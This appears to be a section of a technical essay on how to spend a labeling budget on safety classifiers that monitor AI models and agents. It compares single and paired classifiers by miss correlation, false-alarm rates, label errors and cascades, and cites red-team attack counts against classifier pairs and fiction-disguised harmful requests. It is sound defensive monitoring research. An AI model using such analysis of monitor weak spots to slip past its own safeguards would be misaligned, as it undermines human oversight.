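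This kind of targeting suits random errors better than systematic ones, because a model learns to fit systematic errors, which then no longer stand out. Hakimi and colleagues found something similar. With human labels, their classifiers were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their mistakes, compared with 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's. Reviewing only the items a classifier is unsure about would miss these mistakes.

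The case for new items also assumes that the items are free. If labels are wrong 10% of the time and cost $1 each, buying three labels per item is better once finding or writing each item costs more than about $4. A realistic attack written by a specialist could easily cost that much.

Better labels can be worth more than extra ones in other cases too. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares good labels at $1 each with weak ones at $0.10. Averaged over five tasks with two possible answers, buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less. A mixture was best from $256 to just under $1,024, and above that only good labels were worth buying. Systematic errors in the weak labels would produce this pattern, because buying more labels averages out random errors but leaves systematic ones. The exact amounts won't carry over to other tasks, but a developer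 with $20,000 should be wary of spending all of it on the cheapest labels.

Correcting labels in only one direction can also do harm. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a classifier that scores a language model's replies as the model writes them. In one trial, they relabeled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false-alarm rate halved, but the share of harmful replies that the classifier caught fell by 17 points, because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

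### Wrong labels in the test set

Random errors in test labels don't change which of two classifiers is expected to look more accurate, for the same reason that they don't mislead training. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, to identify the more accurate of two classifiers, a developer should get one label for each of many items instead of several labels for each of fewer items. A pair that blocks whatever either member flags is itself a classifier, so the result also applies when comparing the pair with the single classifier, if the measure is overall accuracy.

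It doesn't cover the miss correlation, which wrong labels can distort badly. Suppose the two classifiers miss independently, but 2% of the test items marked harmful are actually harmless. Both classifiers rightly let those items through, and the test counts each one as a joint miss. The apparent miss rate of each classifier rises from 14.1% to 15.9%, and the apparent joint miss rate doubles from 2.0% to 4.0%. The formula for the miss correlation then gives

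φ = (0.0396 − 0.0252) / (0.159 × 0.841) ≈ 0.11

although the true correlation is zero.

| Items marked harmful that are harmless | Apparent miss correlation | Share of one classifier's misses that the other also seems to miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 14% |
| 2% | 0.11 | 25% |
| 5% | 0.23 | 37% |
| 10% | 0.38 | 52% |
| 20% | 0.55 | 69% |

*Two independent classifiers that each miss 14.1% of truly harmful items.*

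If about 21% of the items marked harmful were actually harmless, an independent pair would look no better than the single classifier when judged by the break-even share of 71%. For a pair with a true correlation of 0.43, about 9% mislabeled items would be enough. Testing the pair directly against the single classifier avoids this problem because wrong labels also raise the single classifier's apparent miss rate. With 2% wrong labels, that rate rises from 10% to 11.8%, so the pair still comes out well ahead.

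Error rates of this size are realistic. Lenin and colleagues checked 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 against their written policy. They attributed 66.6% to real mistakes by the model, 19.4% (about 600) to wrong benchmark labels, and 18.1% to differences between the benchmark's policy and their own. The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes. The figures cover both false alarms and misses, and the people who judged the errors had also built the classifier.

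*GuardReasoner* describes a similar check, in which three annotators relabeled a sample of the classifier's apparent errors. Correcting the labels raised the largest version's average F1 score from 84.1 to 91.0, so wrong labels accounted for about 43% of the gap between its original score and a perfect one. That share is probably too high, because the annotators saw the classifier's answers and explanations, which may have persuaded them. Rechecking only the items that one classifier appeared to get wrong also favors that classifier. On harmful prompts, the corrected labels raised GuardReasoner's score by 8.8 points and that of another classifier, Llama Guard 3, by only 0.9.

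Even labels based on several people's opinions contain errors. Hakimi and colleagues asked an expert to label 120 of their test comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

The opposite mistake, marking a harmful item harmless, can make the pair look better than it is. In the earlier example, two teams share all their systematic errors, and 48 harmful items per 1,000 get past the pair. If one of those teams also labels the test set, it will mark the 40 items missed because of those errors as harmless, and they will drop out of the count of harmful items. The pair will then appear to let through only 8 per 1,000, and the single classifier about 63 instead of 100. The pair's advantage will look like eight to one when it is about two to one.

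The developer can correct the first kind of mistake cheaply, because every harmless item that both classifiers rightly let through shows up as an apparent joint miss. A test with 400 harmful items and a correlation of 0.43 has about 29 apparent joint misses. A specialist who charges $10 an item could reread them for $290, or about 1.5% of the budget, preferably without knowing what either classifier decided. The developer should then remove any harmless items from both the single classifier's results and the pair's. Rereading joint misses can't recover harmful items that the labelers marked harmless, so the test also needs some items labeled by neither team.

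## What the second classifier costs in false alarms

All the break-even correlations so far allow the pair to block up to 2% of harmless items, twice as many as the single classifier. A developer who can accept 2% could also lower the single classifier's threshold until it blocks 2%, and it would then miss less harm, so a fair comparison gives both options the same total false-alarm rate.

Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter because harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 conversations, the single classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks 999 harmless ones. A pair with a miss correlation of 0.43 catches about 93 harmful ones but blocks nearly 2,000 harmless ones. That is about 350 more harmless conversations blocked for each additional harmful one caught.

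*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore compares monitors for AI agents by how much harm each catches within a fixed false-alarm budget. It avoids F1 because F1 depends on how common harm is. The developer's single classifier would have an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that is half harmful, but 0.15 on the traffic above.

Miss counts alone can mislead just as badly. Claude Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21 in Yang's later collection of verdicts, but its false alarms rose from 4 to 76 of 379 harmless actions.

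### The running example at a fixed rate

To hold false alarms fixed, we need to know how a classifier's miss rate changes with its threshold. In a simple model, the scores of harmless and harmful items each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless items and d, the separation, for harmful ones. With a threshold of t, the miss rate is Φ(t − d), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

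A 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 2.33. The single classifier misses 10% there, so its separation is about 3.61. Each half-budget classifier misses 14.1%, so its separation is about 3.40. If their false alarms never coincide, each can block only 0.5% of harmless items, which raises the threshold to 2.58 and the miss rate to Φ(2.58 − 3.40), or about 20.5%. The break-even correlation becomes

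φ* = (0.10 − 0.042) / (0.205 × 0.795) ≈ 0.36

compared with 0.66 before. The second classifier now has to catch 51% of the first one's misses instead of 29%. Allowing both options 2% false alarms gives a similar answer. The single classifier then misses 6.0%, and the break-even is 0.33.

| Learning-curve exponent | Break-even φ, 1% false alarms each | Break-even φ, 1% in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
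| 1/4 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 1/2 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

When total false alarms are capped, adding a second classifier can increase misses, even if it takes no labels from the first. If both classifiers had the full 20,000 labels, each would miss 15.1% of harmful cases at a 0.5% false-alarm rate. Together they would let through more harm than either one alone at a 1% false-alarm rate if the correlation between their misses were above 0.60. Adding a classifier can't increase misses if false alarms are allowed to rise.

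Yang's median correlation between model judges is 0.43, above the square-root curve's break-even value of 0.36, so on that curve a pair with this correlation would do worse than the single classifier. The pair would still do better on the flatter curves in the table, which are closer to most of the measured ones. The near-zero correlation between rules and judges is below every break-even value, including the lowest, 0.12 for the steepest curve. These comparisons are rough, because Yang's safeguards reviewed agents' actions and had different false-alarm rates. The rules, for example, raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, or 6.9%.

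A harmless item that both classifiers flag counts only once toward the fixed total of false alarms, so overlap makes that total easier to meet. In Yang's data, the rules and a DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms and shared six (35%). With that much overlap, each of the developer's classifiers could block 0.61% of harmless items and would miss 18.6% of harmful ones, which puts the break-even at 0.43. But the other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the rules, so a developer shouldn't count on that much overlap.

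### Other ways to combine two classifiers

The system could instead block an item only when both classifiers flag it. If their false alarms are independent, each can flag 10% of harmless items and the pair will block only 1%. At that threshold, each classifier misses only 1.7% of harmful items, and 3.4% get through because at least one classifier misses them. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) uses this reasoning for a larger group of detectors that vote. If they err roughly independently, the chance of a false alarm falls exponentially as the group grows, so each detector can have a looser threshold. Correlation reduces this benefit: if the two classifiers' false alarms had a correlation of 0.3, as those of the rules and the DeepSeek judge did, the pair would block 3.7% of harmless items instead of 1%.

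Averaging the two scores and applying one threshold uses more information, because a near miss by one classifier can add to a weak suspicion from the other. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores among harmful items, and assume it is the same among harmless ones. The average has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2, so its separation is

3.400 / √((1 + ρ)/2)

This exceeds the single classifier's 3.608 as long as ρ is below about 0.78.

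That limit isn't comparable to the break-even values for misses, because it is a score correlation and they are miss correlations. The score correlation measures whether items that score unusually low on one classifier also do so on the other, whatever the threshold. The miss correlation depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, so it is lower for the same pair. In the normal model, two classifiers that each miss 14.1% and have a score correlation of 0.70 have a miss correlation of 0.43.

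| Score correlation | Miss correlation at 1% false alarms each | Either may block | Both must agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 42 | 34 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 87 | 81 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 108 | 104 | 87 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 130 | 129 | 123 |

*Harmful items let through per 1,000 under the normal model, with total false alarms held at 1%. The single classifier lets through 100.*

A pair as similar as Yang's judges would therefore do worse than the single classifier if either one alone could block, but better if the developer averaged their scores. When either one can block, the pair and the single classifier do equally well at a score correlation of about 0.63.

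Averaging looks better in the table partly because the model assumes that harmful items a classifier misses still score close to the threshold. A classifier trained on systematically wrong labels can give a harmful item a very low score, which pulls down the average. Suppose one classifier gives harmful requests disguised as fiction the same scores as harmless text, while the other scores them like any other harmful request. If the scores are otherwise independent, averaging lets through 47% of these requests, compared with 20% if either classifier may block and 90% if both must agree to block. Catching one team's systematic errors is the main reason to pay for separate labels, so a developer who expects many such errors has a good reason to let either classifier block.

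### Checking only the uncertain cases

A second classifier can also run on only part of the traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, in which a probe that uses little compute classifies the clear cases and a language model that uses more compute checks those in between. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reverses the usual order, in which the model that uses the least compute runs first. Instead, the most accurate model runs first, and weaker models check only the items it classifies with the least confidence.

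A cascade saves computing but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, and it can lose some of the second classifier's benefit. Suppose the first classifier sends the second only the items that score above a threshold, which 5.5% of harmless traffic exceeds, and the system averages both scores for those items. With a score correlation of 0.7, about 90 harmful items per 1,000 get through, compared with 87 if both classifiers score everything. The loss is larger when the classifiers complement each other better. With independent scores, about 38 get through instead of 7, because the second classifier never scores the harmful items that fall below the first one's threshold.

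### Many weak sensors or a few good ones

Engineers who design sensor networks face a similar choice. With a fixed supply of power, they can install a few strong sensors or many weak ones. Each sensor sends a summary of what it observes to a central unit, which decides whether a signal is present.

*Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) gives the main theorem. Under a limit on total resources, it is asymptotically optimal for every sensor to use the same rule for turning observations into messages, provided the observations are independent and identically distributed given whether the signal is present. That is, as the budget and the number of sensors grow, no other arrangement makes the probability of error fall at a faster exponential rate.

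The designer can then compare sensor types by the information each provides per unit of resource. Sensors that send a single bit are therefore best if that bit keeps more than half of the information in the full observation. This condition holds for a known signal in Gaussian noise, so in that case many crude sensors outperform fewer detailed ones. In *Large System Decentralized Detection Performance Under Communication Constraints*, Jayaweera likewise found that combining many mediocre decisions works better than combining a few very good ones, even when bandwidth is limited as well as power.

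For classifiers with a fixed false-alarm rate, the corresponding measure of information is d²/2 in the normal model. This is 6.5 for the single classifier and 5.8 for each half-budget one. Two independent half-budget classifiers therefore provide 1.78 times as much information as the single classifier for the same number of labels, and ten classifiers with 2,000 labels each would provide six times as much. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the developer should keep dividing the budget.

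But classifiers don't meet its main condition, which is that each sensor takes its own measurement with its own noise. The classifiers all take the same text as input. Research on correlated observations has mostly dealt with particular cases, such as the two-sensor Gaussian problems listed in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025).

Chamberland and Veeravalli (2006), in *How Dense Should a Sensor Network Be for Detection With Correlated Observations?*, studied sensors spaced along a line, with a fixed amount of power per unit of length. Observations became more correlated as the sensors got closer. When the signal was known, correlation lowered performance, but using more but weaker sensors always raised it. When the signal was random, performance peaked at a finite density and then declined.

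Even the first of these results doesn't transfer directly to labeling. In that model, more power only makes a sensor's transmission clearer, so a weak sensor observes as well as a strong one, and the noise in its messages averages out across the network. But a classifier trained on fewer labels produces less accurate scores. If the correlation between scores stays the same however many classifiers share the developer's budget, the benefit of averaging soon reaches a limit.

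| Classifiers | Labels each | Let through, score correlation 0.5 | Let through, score correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 55 | 87 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 46 | 102 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 73 | 170 |

*Harmful items per 1,000, with scores averaged and total false alarms held at 1%.*

At a correlation of 0.7, two classifiers work best. At 0.5, four do somewhat better than two, but most of the gain comes from adding the second, and a developer would have to set up two more labeling teams to use four.

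### Safety classifiers combined at a fixed rate

Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of three real safety classifiers in this way, setting every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They tested the systems on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about weapons. One classifier was a probe on the protected model's internal activations, and the other two were separate language models of different sizes.

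Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger language model stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the scores of the two language models brought only a modest gain. The two language models' scores were also more strongly rank-correlated on the attacks than those of the probe and the larger model, as we would expect from the argument for averaging. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger model.

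This result supports adding a second classifier more than adding a second labeling team. The probe learned from about a quarter of the same training examples, and adding more didn't improve it. Its scores differed because it used different information. In the developer's example, suppose two classifiers trained on all 20,000 labels had a score correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores would let through about 85 harmful items per 1,000, and separate labels would do better only if they lowered the correlation below about 0.69. A different type of classifier might lower the correlation that much without dividing the labels.

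Cunningham and colleagues also found that one classifier did better than two in a comparison of two systems. The older system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's reply. The newer one used a single classifier that read both together. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the pair and two in 226,000 against the single classifier, about half the rate. With so few vulnerabilities, that difference could easily be luck. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the single classifier would occur about one time in four. The single classifier also cost 50% more to run and had context that neither classifier in the pair had.

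Both systems used thresholds that corresponded to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but in their first week on real traffic the pair refused 0.073% of queries and the single classifier refused 0.038%. The two systems protected different models, so their traffic may have differed too. Measuring each classifier in a pair separately can be even less reliable. The stack of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled refused 83% of harmless prompts, although separate measurements had predicted 60%. A developer should therefore set the thresholds by running the whole pair on harmless traffic from its own users. This needs few labels if nearly all the traffic is harmless, because people have to check only the items that the pair would block.
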